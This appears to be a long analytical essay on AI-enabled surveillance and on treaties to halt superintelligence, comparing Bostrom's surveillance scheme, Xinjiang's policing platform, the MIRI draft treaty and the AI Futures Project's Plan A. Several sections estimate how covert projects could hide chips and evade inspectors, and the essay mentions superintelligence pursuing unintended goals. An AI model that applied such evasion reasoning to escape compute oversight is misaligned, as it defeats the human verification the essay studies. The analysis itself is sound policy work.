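Computing tends to get cheaper, while wages usually rise. If the cost of every technical item fell by 90 percent, the total would be about $89, and paying reviewers and police officers would make up more than half of it. The total would then depend mainly on how often the software raised a false alarm.

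One false alarm per person per month is a demanding standard. If the software judges each waking minute separately, it can wrongly flag only one minute in 29,000. At that rate, a country with East Germany's population would need about 18,000 full-time reviewers, a fifth of the Stasi's staff. With one false alarm per person per week, it would need 77,000, not far short of the Stasi's total.

Bostrom suggests that volunteers, or conscripts, could do some of this work. The software would send each suspicious recording to 100 random citizens, and the authorities would see it if at least ten thought it needed a closer look. But if the software flagged each person once a month, everyone would have to watch 1,200 recordings a year. At ten minutes each, that is 200 hours, or five working weeks.

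The table leaves out the costs of courts, prisons and dealing with people who refuse to wear the tag. It also leaves out savings. Bostrom thinks that if the system works as advertised, it might pay for itself at $140 a person by nearly eliminating many crimes.

### What states have done with AI

No state has built anything like the freedom tag, but many use AI to watch people. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) lists examples under several kinds of government. China's Sharp Eyes programme connects more than 200 million cameras and is meant to cover all public space. India's Central Monitoring System lets officials tap communications without going through the phone companies. Dutch authorities used a secret model to score people for the risk of welfare fraud, and members of parliament learned of it only after a leak. Most of these examples show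 what governments bought or built, which is only weak evidence of how well the systems work.

The best-documented modern surveillance system, in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, needed a great many people, although Barez and colleagues say that such systems have no human in the loop. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines records from cameras, Wi-Fi networks and police checkpoints, and flags people it rates as risky. When Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's app in 2019, it found that the grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity and often avoiding the front door. Officers then had to visit and question the people flagged.

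According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant internment camps, and formally detained another 706. Software made the list easy to produce, and the government had little need to find out who on it was dangerous because it was willing to intern nearly two-thirds of the people listed.

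There is also evidence that surveillance technology reduces protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched Chinese government purchases from the 2010s with protests reported in the news. After unrest in an area, the local police bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras.

The economists used the weather to test whether the purchases worked. The police buy most where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places that had bought a lot with places that had not would be misleading. More people protest when the weather is good, and local politics does not affect the weather. In places that had already bought more facial recognition, good weather increased protests by less than it did elsewhere.

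This is fairly good evidence that the purchases helped suppress protest, but the effect of the software is hard to separate from that of the cameras. A police force with better surveillance may also be better at keeping protests out of the news. The data come from before language models were good enough for police work.

There is much less evidence about language models, and it is more recent. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples, apparently meant to help a language model flag posts for Chinese censors. Older filters look mainly for banned words, so people evade them with puns and allusions. A language model can often recognise a complaint from its meaning. The leak shows that somebody was building such a system, but not how many posts it caught or who used it.

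OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had banned several users who appeared to have links to the Chinese government. One had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of the movements of Uyghurs and other people the police considered high-risk. This is evidence that an official or contractor wanted such a system, but somebody still had to build it and get it to work.

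Governments can also censor the AI models that people use. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu found that chatbots made in China refused to answer political questions about the country more often than chatbots made elsewhere. A user who gets a vague answer may not realise that anything is missing, so this kind of censorship is a low-effort form of what Margaret Roberts calls friction.

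Companies that sell surveillance have a reason to exaggerate what it can do. Axon, an American police supplier, sells software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings, and has promised that it will save officers a lot of time. But when Ian Adams and colleagues ran a trial in a New Hampshire police department, officers using the software finished their reports no faster than officers without it. Drafting a report is also much easier than recognising a conspiracy.

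### What cheap analysis leaves unsolved

Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, meeting even that standard requires a test that wrongly flags no more than 0.01 percent of innocent people. Using a test that wrongly flags 1 percent would mean jailing 10,000 innocent people for each plotter, or about 83 million worldwide.

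A government would have trouble knowing in advance which of these tests it had. Engineers measure a program's errors by running it on cases where they know the answer, but nobody has examples of a crime that no one has committed. The engineers would have to use invented plots, and real plotters might behave differently.

For some technologies, a camera also misses the activity that needs policing. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because the tag could record what people type and what appears on their screens. But it could not record what a computer does after its owner walks away. A researcher who starts training a prohibited AI model looks much like one who starts a permitted program, and the training may then run unattended for weeks.

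Sensors fail, too, and some places have no signal or power. In the table, each tag sends about 220 gigabytes a month, roughly ten times what an average smartphone uses. If one tag in a thousand stopped working each day in a country of 10 million people, the police would have 10,000 failed tags to check daily. Someone who wanted to go unobserved for an afternoon could disable their tag and pass it off as one of these failures.

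People who know that software is monitoring them will try to mislead it. Barez and colleagues want researchers to develop tools that scramble faces in images or disguise internet traffic, but they concede that such tools can stop working when the state updates its model. A state that keeps its recordings can also search them again years later with better software. But a trick that fools one tag will probably fool every tag running the same software, while Stasi informers might not all have fallen for the same trick.

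### Replacing the officials

Someone still has to decide what counts as suspicious, who is exempt and what happens after an alarm. Officials willing to disguise a bitcoin miner's electricity use would presumably delete alarms as well. With an automated system, a violator would have fewer officials to bribe, but each official could hide much more.

However, automation would also let a ruler do without many officials he cannot trust. North Korea's signature checks, for example, leave no inspector to bribe. In Leipzig in 1989, the local commanders held back, but machines might not have. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that autonomous weapons could let one person control entire armies.

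Bostrom notes in a footnote that rulers have usually had practical reasons not to kill much of their own population, since mass killing provokes revolts and wrecks the economy. An AI police force that could suppress any revolt and robots that could replace the workers would remove both reasons. He adds that the same machines would probably weaken the motive for mass killing, because a ruler could stay in power without it and keep everyone comfortable with a small part of a much larger income.

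The argument from automation is convincing for routine enforcement, where most of the bribery in North Korea and China took place, but less so for the people who maintain the system. A ruler with 100,000 informers loses little if one is disloyal, but one disloyal engineer might disable the whole network. The ruler could watch a few dozen engineers closely, so he would probably still be safer than before.

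Bostrom suggests designing the system so that several independent parties must agree before it operates, with each seeing only the information it needs. This might limit abuse in a country where courts and opposition parties are already strong, but a dictator would have no reason to accept it.

Automation would not fully solve the dictator's dilemma either. Recordings reach the capital without passing through frightened officials, so a ruler would hear about local failures sooner. But people who know they are being recorded will say what he wants to hear.

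### Caplan on lasting totalitarianism

If AI can strengthen a regime this much, it might also keep it in power. The economist Bryan Caplan considered this danger in a 2008 chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He defines totalitarian governments as those that try to remake people into willing servants of their rulers. He thinks such governments are bad at anticipating disasters, partly because of the dictator's dilemma. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Caplan says totalitarian methods work very well for goals that a state can reach by brute force, and enforcing a ban is partly such a goal.

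The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Nazi Germany survived for less than thirteen years, and both the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In extracts on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether this was inherent in such regimes or just luck. He argues that their main weakness is succession, because a regime lasts only if each new leader still believes in it. It therefore has to shield future leaders from foreign ideas, but a country that shuts out the world falls behind its rivals. Caplan fears any technology that would solve the problem of succession, and any movement towards world government, because a world government would have no rivals to fall behind.

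Advanced AI might be such a technology. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI systems as capable as people could preserve a detailed record of a ruler's aims and keep enforcing them long after he died. These systems would not age or stop supporting the regime unless someone changed them. This is still speculation, because it requires AI systems to interpret their instructions the same way for centuries, even in circumstances their makers never imagined.

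Caplan gave a 5 percent probability to a world totalitarian government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. He admitted this involved guesswork, and wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the idea. But his conclusion was almost the opposite of Bostrom's. He thought exaggerated fears of catastrophe could become the excuse for a world government, which might turn out to be the real catastrophe.

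Bostrom gives a partial reply in his paper, arguing that even if a well-meant surveillance system carries some risk of tyranny, building it carefully in calm times might prevent a worse government from building one in a panic. North Korea gives some support to his worry about panics, since its shoot-on-sight border order outlasted the pandemic. But it also supports Caplan, because the government used a real danger as its excuse.

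Another objection is that a regime with this much control would stagnate. Frey describes Chinese officials who pursued patent targets and filled the registries with low-value patents, and companies that spend money and attention on political connections instead of research. But in the surveillance industry, Beraja and colleagues found that firms that won police contracts went on to develop more software, including products for private customers. Both findings could be true of the same country, which might become very good at watching people while the rest of its economy fell behind. Falling behind is dangerous for a government with rivals, which a world government would not have.

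## Proposals to police AI chips and AI development

Bostrom's freedom tags would monitor people, and they would probably need something close to a world government. Two more recent proposals would mainly monitor chips and data centres, and would have rivals the United States and China inspect each other. Both aim to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, before researchers know how to make it safe. The fear behind both is that an ASI might pursue goals nobody intended and kill everyone. Researchers call the problem of preventing this "alignment".

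According to the first proposal, an escape from the agreement "cannot be allowed to happen even once". If that is right, only total control would be sufficient to enforce a ban on ASI.

### A halt enforced through chips

The first proposal is a draft treaty that would halt progress towards ASI, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has warned about advanced AI for many years.

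The treaty limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The 10^24 limit is low by current standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation. The limit for further training of existing models is stricter, at 10^23 FLOP.

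Inspectors cannot count the operations in every computer, so the treaty also limits hardware. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and four years to reach the prohibition threshold. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore break the monitoring rules fairly easily, but training a prohibited model would be very slow.

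Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China run the system through an Executive Council, which other countries might join later. A technical body under the council would track chips, inspect their use and propose changes to the limits. Each government would keep using its own satellites and spies, because neither would trust the technical body alone. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to cover every country. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips and might face sanctions, or stronger action if they tried to build artificial superintelligence.

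Under the treaty, people could keep using today's AI models, and companies could develop narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The treaty would not restrict ordinary computers, which fall far below its hardware limit.

The treaty would ban research that leads towards artificial superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, one H100 chip could do the work of today's 16 after about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own, which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress.

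In the version presented at a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues mention a late 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence. They still concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their treaty and suggest building up to it in stages.

### A gradual route to superintelligence

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story of what it thinks governments should do. In the story, companies would build artificial superintelligence (ASI) around 2030 without a deal, but the world makes one that delays it until 2040.

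According to *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", where each country's auditors could inspect the other's work. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, wrote some of the plan's text, so he is not a neutral source on it.

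Unlike the MIRI treaty, Plan A lets AI development continue. From the early 2030s, the two governments would gradually raise a shared limit on the abilities of new models. Private companies would still train the models and sell access to them. In the mid-2030s, development would pause at roughly the level of the best human experts, and AIs at that level would spend years working on alignment. Around 2040, once people were confident that the AIs were safe, the AIs would take final control of matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected or appointed leaders kept control of ordinary policy.

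Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory and a share of the income, but they would have little say in what the rules were. Nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop, and people could keep any open-weight models they already had, meaning models whose trained numbers anyone can download and run.

The plan would be enforced partly by leaving each country's data centres exposed to attack by the other. American computing power would go to places such as Mongolia, where China could easily destroy it if the United States broke the deal. Alexander adds that the chips would eventually carry software that let either government stop them remotely.

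Alexander thinks China would accept a deal because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that a deal can benefit China as a country while weakening the few leaders who would have to sign it. Another reader replied that losing to the United States would weaken them even more. This reply is convincing only if the leaders believe that ASI is near, and the reader who made it thought neither government was yet taking that prospect seriously enough.

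### What inspectors cannot yet check

Governments could find most large data centres with existing methods. They can follow sales records, look for heavy power use, study satellite images and question employees. Scher and colleagues propose combining all of these with surprise inspections.

An inspector who knows where the chips are still has to determine what they are being used for. A server full of H100s draws power and gives off heat whether it is answering customers' questions or training a prohibited model. The inspector has to tell these uses apart without copying the company's secrets or reading its customers' messages.

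Alexander writes that the technology for this would take one or two years to get ready. Scher and colleagues are more cautious, and expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first because they describe remote checks as at an early stage. Such checks are also unreliable on chips whose location nobody knows, because the owner can decline to install the necessary software. Alexander admits that the proper version of the remote off switch may arrive late and that inspectors might have to use a cruder one.

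The distinction between training and use is also becoming less helpful, because some recent models do better when they use more computation on each answer. A rule that limits only training would not cover these gains, and Scher and colleagues list them among the developments that could undermine their agreement.

Plan A needs more inventions later. A co-author told a reader that by 2040 the world would be very confident that no covert project existed, thanks partly to reliable lie detectors and to verification that protects privacy. Plan A puts the chance of such lie detectors appearing in its scenario at about two in three. It says inspectors would very likely find a covert project without them, but is less sure of this.

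Another reader pointed out that the plan sets a target of 99.99 percent confidence that 99.9 percent of computing power has been verified, but found no comparable figures for how much forbidden research someone could hide inside approved data traffic. The complaint is fair, because a treaty partner who expects cheating will look for activity that the plan doesn't measure.

### How many chips could stay hidden

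According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. A hidden share of 1.5 percent is therefore a pessimistic case by the project's own estimate.

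These are forecasters' judgements, and nobody has tried such a search, but smuggling estimates allow a rough check. By Epoch AI's median estimate, chips smuggled to China made up about 4 percent of the world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so American investigators would have had to find two-thirds of them to locate 98.5 percent of the stock. But Plan A assumes a stock of about 200 million at the start of 2029, of which those same chips would be only 0.3 percent. Whether 98.5 percent is realistic therefore depends on smuggling growing much more slowly than the legal market.

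Even a small share of such a large stock is a lot of computing power. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If the stock is 200 million H100-equivalents, 1.5 percent is 3 million, more than four times what xAI had at the end of 2025.

Even with today's stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, someone who hid 1.5 percent of the chips and could run them together at half speed would reach the MIRI treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two and a half hours. In 100 days, they could train a model with nearly 1,000 times that much computation.

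### Four years or more than a decade

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. A simple calculation gives a much shorter time.

Suppose the hidden project keeps a constant share h of the chips and wants to match a training run that used the whole stock at the start of the deal. It must then become 1/h times as efficient. If methods improve by a factor g each year, this takes

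t = ln(1/h) / ln(g)

years. For a share of 1.5 percent, the necessary gain is 67-fold. The table also shows a smaller project with 0.25 percent. The threefold rate is the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, while the slower and faster rates are assumptions that show how much the answer depends on it.

| Hidden share | Gain needed | Years at 1.5x a year | Years at 3x a year | Years at 6x a year |
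|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 67-fold | 10.4 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.25% | 400-fold | 14.8 | 5.5 | 3.3 |

At the historical rate, a project with 1.5 percent would need about 3.8 years. To hold it back for a decade, the world would have to slow progress to about 1.5x a year.

Part of the difference comes from the size of the project. When a reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do what the leading companies could have done in one, an author replied that it would have far fewer chips. In that branch of the story, the AI Futures Project gives the covert project about 500,000 of 200 million H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent. Alexander gives the ten-year figure for a share six times as large. With the smaller share, the project would take a decade or more only if progress were no faster than about 1.8x a year.

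Plan A also assumes that methods improve more slowly under the deal. Most progress is meant to come from adding chips, which a hidden project cannot easily do. Companies would have to publish their research, so they would gain less from paying for it. One sceptical reader doubted that regulators could do more than halve the pace of progress. Halving it doubles the times in the table's 3x column, to 7.6 years for the larger project and 10.9 for the smaller one. Plan A's figure is therefore believable for a project with 0.25 percent of the chips, but for one with 1.5 percent it needs a slowdown that would be hard to achieve.

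Publication also helps covert teams, which can read the same papers as everyone else. The paper argues that some advances are hard to copy from publications alone. A publication can describe a new model design but can't hold a huge library of training exercises, and some methods work well only with a great deal of computing power. A reader who shared this view estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, a small project would improve much more slowly than the historical average suggests.

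The simple calculation also overstates the hidden project's difficulty in one respect, because no company trains a model on all the world's chips. If the largest run used 5 percent of them, a project with 1.5 percent would need only a threefold gain to match it, or about one more year at the historical rate. The project could also train for longer.

A covert project that matched such a run might still not take the lead. Under Plan A, everyone else's AI keeps improving, so the project would have to improve faster to overtake it. Under a complete halt, it could take the lead simply by continuing to work. For this reason, one of Plan A's authors thinks that 100,000 hidden chips would matter little under Plan A but might matter a good deal if the rest of the world had shut AI development down. The MIRI treaty relies more on its research ban to slow covert projects, and on the risk that someone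 will expose them.

Investigators also have more chances to find the project the longer it runs. If they have a 10 percent chance each year, the project has a 66 percent chance of surviving four years but only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten. These figures assume that nobody in the inspectorate is protecting it. A reader added that chips wear out after about five years of use, so a project without new chips would gradually shrink.

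### Many sites and ordinary computers

A developer evading the rules might try to avoid large buildings by spreading training over many sites. Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, writes that the largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, and still used specialised AI chips. Scher and colleagues chose their limit of 16 chips partly to make it hard to assemble a large run from many small, unmonitored clusters.

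Phones and laptops are even less suitable. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Alexander concludes that not even the Chinese government could secretly use that many devices.

His conclusion is sound for today's methods, but the number of devices needed also falls as methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the same task would need about 0.1 percent of the world's devices after four years, down from 7.5 percent. That would still be millions of machines, though a large state might find a way to use them.

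Alexander also considers the problem of a boom in consumer electronics. If production were heading for about twice its current level, Plan A would have governments cap it with tradable permits or require chips that cannot train AI. He expects this to happen in the mid-2030s without an AI-driven surge in growth. The plan would then affect ordinary buyers for the first time, though he thinks they would notice it only as a tax.

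Neither proposal works once training a dangerous AI takes little hardware. Alexander writes that when a university laboratory's equipment is enough, no deal can rule out cheating, because anyone might be hiding a few machines. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Both proposals can therefore only delay dangerous AI, and the length of the delay depends mainly on the pace of research.

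### Chips and controlled medicines

Many people called Plan A an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". They argued that if two governments must know where every AI chip is and what it is doing, those governments are building a surveillance state.

Alexander replies that the rules resemble those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. American factories that make these medicines and pharmacies that buy them must register with the government and accept inspections, and every sale goes into a database that doctors can search. The system annoys doctors and patients, who fill in extra forms, miss prescriptions and sometimes face severe shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs only about $14, and most people who don't make, sell or take such medicines never notice the rules.

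He argues that chips should be easier because there are fewer factories, owned by larger companies. He guesses that Plan A would move chipmaking from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation and raise prices by a few percent. He points out that hardly anyone objected to the Trump administration's chip rules of January 2026, which include checks on customers' customers. However, those rules cover only certain sales to China, so the muted response is weak evidence of how Americans would react to permanent inspections at home.

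Alexander is right that inspections under Plan A would fall on a few hundred companies. The plan does not require police to search homes, whereas Bostrom's scheme would put a camera on everyone.

Alexander's comparison with prescription medicine is weaker on what happens when the rules fail. Medicine regulators can tolerate some pills reaching people without prescriptions, but governments could not accept even one hidden project that might end civilisation. Although the rules for chips begin like the rules for Xanax, governments would have much stronger reasons to enforce them like the ban on cocaine, which Alexander himself says led to police raids without warning and street searches. Each suspicion of missing chips would be a reason to look further, first in warehouses and then perhaps in private offices and email.

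### Open-weight models

Alexander accepts that one part of Plan A would somewhat reduce people's freedom. From 2030, the United States and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models. Anyone can privately run and change such a model, so no company or government can later take it away or add safeguards.

He doubts that the loss would be large. The best open-weight models already cost more than $100 million to train, and if the cost reached $10 billion, few companies would give their models away. Police would not have to search anyone's computer, since the ban would apply to the few companies able to train such models. This part of the argument is convincing because only a large data centre can train one, even though the finished model is as easy to copy as a samizdat text.

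Plan A would ban open weights but require companies to publish their methods, so that anyone with enough permitted computing power could build a similar model. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander is less hopeful. He notes that a less idealistic government could pass the ban without the duty to publish, and that the United States could press foreign companies to block American users. The public would then depend on a few approved suppliers, without published methods or foreign companies as an alternative.

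Another reader argued that people might use published methods to make existing open-weight models dangerous. Plan A leaves those models in circulation, and no government could reliably collect all the copies.

### Watching researchers

Unlike chip rules, which apply to companies, limits on research restrict what people may study and tell each other. Under the MIRI treaty, governments would check compliance through interviews, informants within organisations and their own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. Even the Stasi had enough staff to watch a group of roughly that size around the clock, so a modern state could do it too.

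The authors say they dislike restricting research and would keep the checks as unintrusive as possible, but they see no alternative because a limit on computing power alone loses its effect as methods improve. They also point out that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons.

That precedent fits AI only partly. A nuclear physicist who reads a secret paper still needs fissile material, but a programmer with a much better training method may need only a modest number of chips. Machine learning is also part of ordinary work in medicine, finance and engineering, so officials would have to decide which work in a large field to restrict. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and should exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers. Another clause presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission is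 trying to build ASI, which a prosecutor could use against someone who had merely misunderstood the rules.

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to ideas by requiring companies to publish their research. Some readers thought this was its greatest weakness. One wanted only researchers with security clearances to learn about advanced methods, and wanted spreading those methods to be a serious crime. The AI Futures Project replied that restricting speech is generally bad and would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. But it was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them and found ways to reduce the harm.

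The proposal does not fully avoid the problem. According to a podcast host, one of its authors agreed that slowing research would depend mainly on regulators, not on publication alone. Those regulators would need to know what companies were working on, and some of their staff would have to decide which ideas were too useful.

### Who decides, and when it ends

A sceptical reader imagined how such decisions might go. An Indian company publishes a method that makes its model slightly smarter, and the Indian regulator approves it. The American agency has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry about the effect of an ocean data centre on fish. By the time the agency raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. Regulators do tend to act slowly on ambiguous evidence when they have several other disputes to handle.

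Under Plan A, the two governments would share a limit that they could raise, but it is much less clear how they would settle a disagreement about whether a model is safe enough. Inspections might not settle it, since governments remained suspicious of Iraq whatever the inspectors reported. The AI Futures Project has also said it is especially uncertain about how the American government should be organised under the plan.

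The MIRI draft is more specific. Its technical body can tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. This helps prevent officials from keeping temporary powers. However, the council, whose tasks include approving surprise inspections, can make new decisions only by consensus. Taken on its own, this article would let China or the United States block an inspection of its own sites.

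The same rule could make the halt hard to end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment research has a long record of success and experts agree that its methods work, but they leave the exact conditions open. If lifting the restrictions required consensus, either government could keep them in place because it had found other uses for them. An official whose career depended on finding dangerous research would also have little reason to report that the danger had passed.

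Plan A is less likely to drag on, because it predicts that the deal will fall apart if it lasts too long. Alexander cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. If Plan A collapsed, both countries would have far more chips than when it began, and every competent company would know the latest methods.

### The risk of lasting tyranny

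A government that can switch off any data centre has great power over an economy that runs on AI. Under Plan A, two governments would share that power, and they would also closely monitor special zones where AI-driven industry could grow. If they began to put each other's interests ahead of those of their own voters or subjects, people elsewhere would have few ways to resist. At the end of the plan, AIs would guard the nuclear weapons against coups, and a mistake about whose interests those AIs served might be permanent.

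Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse. If a company builds an ASI that obeys its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. They would limit abuse by defining each authority narrowly, publishing how officials use it and requiring several countries to agree. Alexander similarly argues that Plan A gives legislatures time to protect their own powers, because it slows development and spreads it over more companies and countries. He asks critics to explain what they would do instead.

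This is a good answer to anyone who expects ASI soon, because in that case leaving companies alone also risks tyranny. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks ASI is decades away or impossible, since they see no danger that the new state powers would prevent. Having two governments in charge is also safer than one, as long as they remain rivals, because each has a reason to expose the other's cheating. But neither has much reason to expose how the other treats its own citizens.

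Finally, Alexander replies that nobody will adopt Plan A until the danger is obvious, so sceptics have little to fear now. But waiting makes the plan harder to carry out. Scher and colleagues warn that with each year of delay, more chips spread around the world and governments have more time to build secret facilities. By the time the evidence convinced most people, inspectors might need much more intrusive powers to find the same share of the chips.
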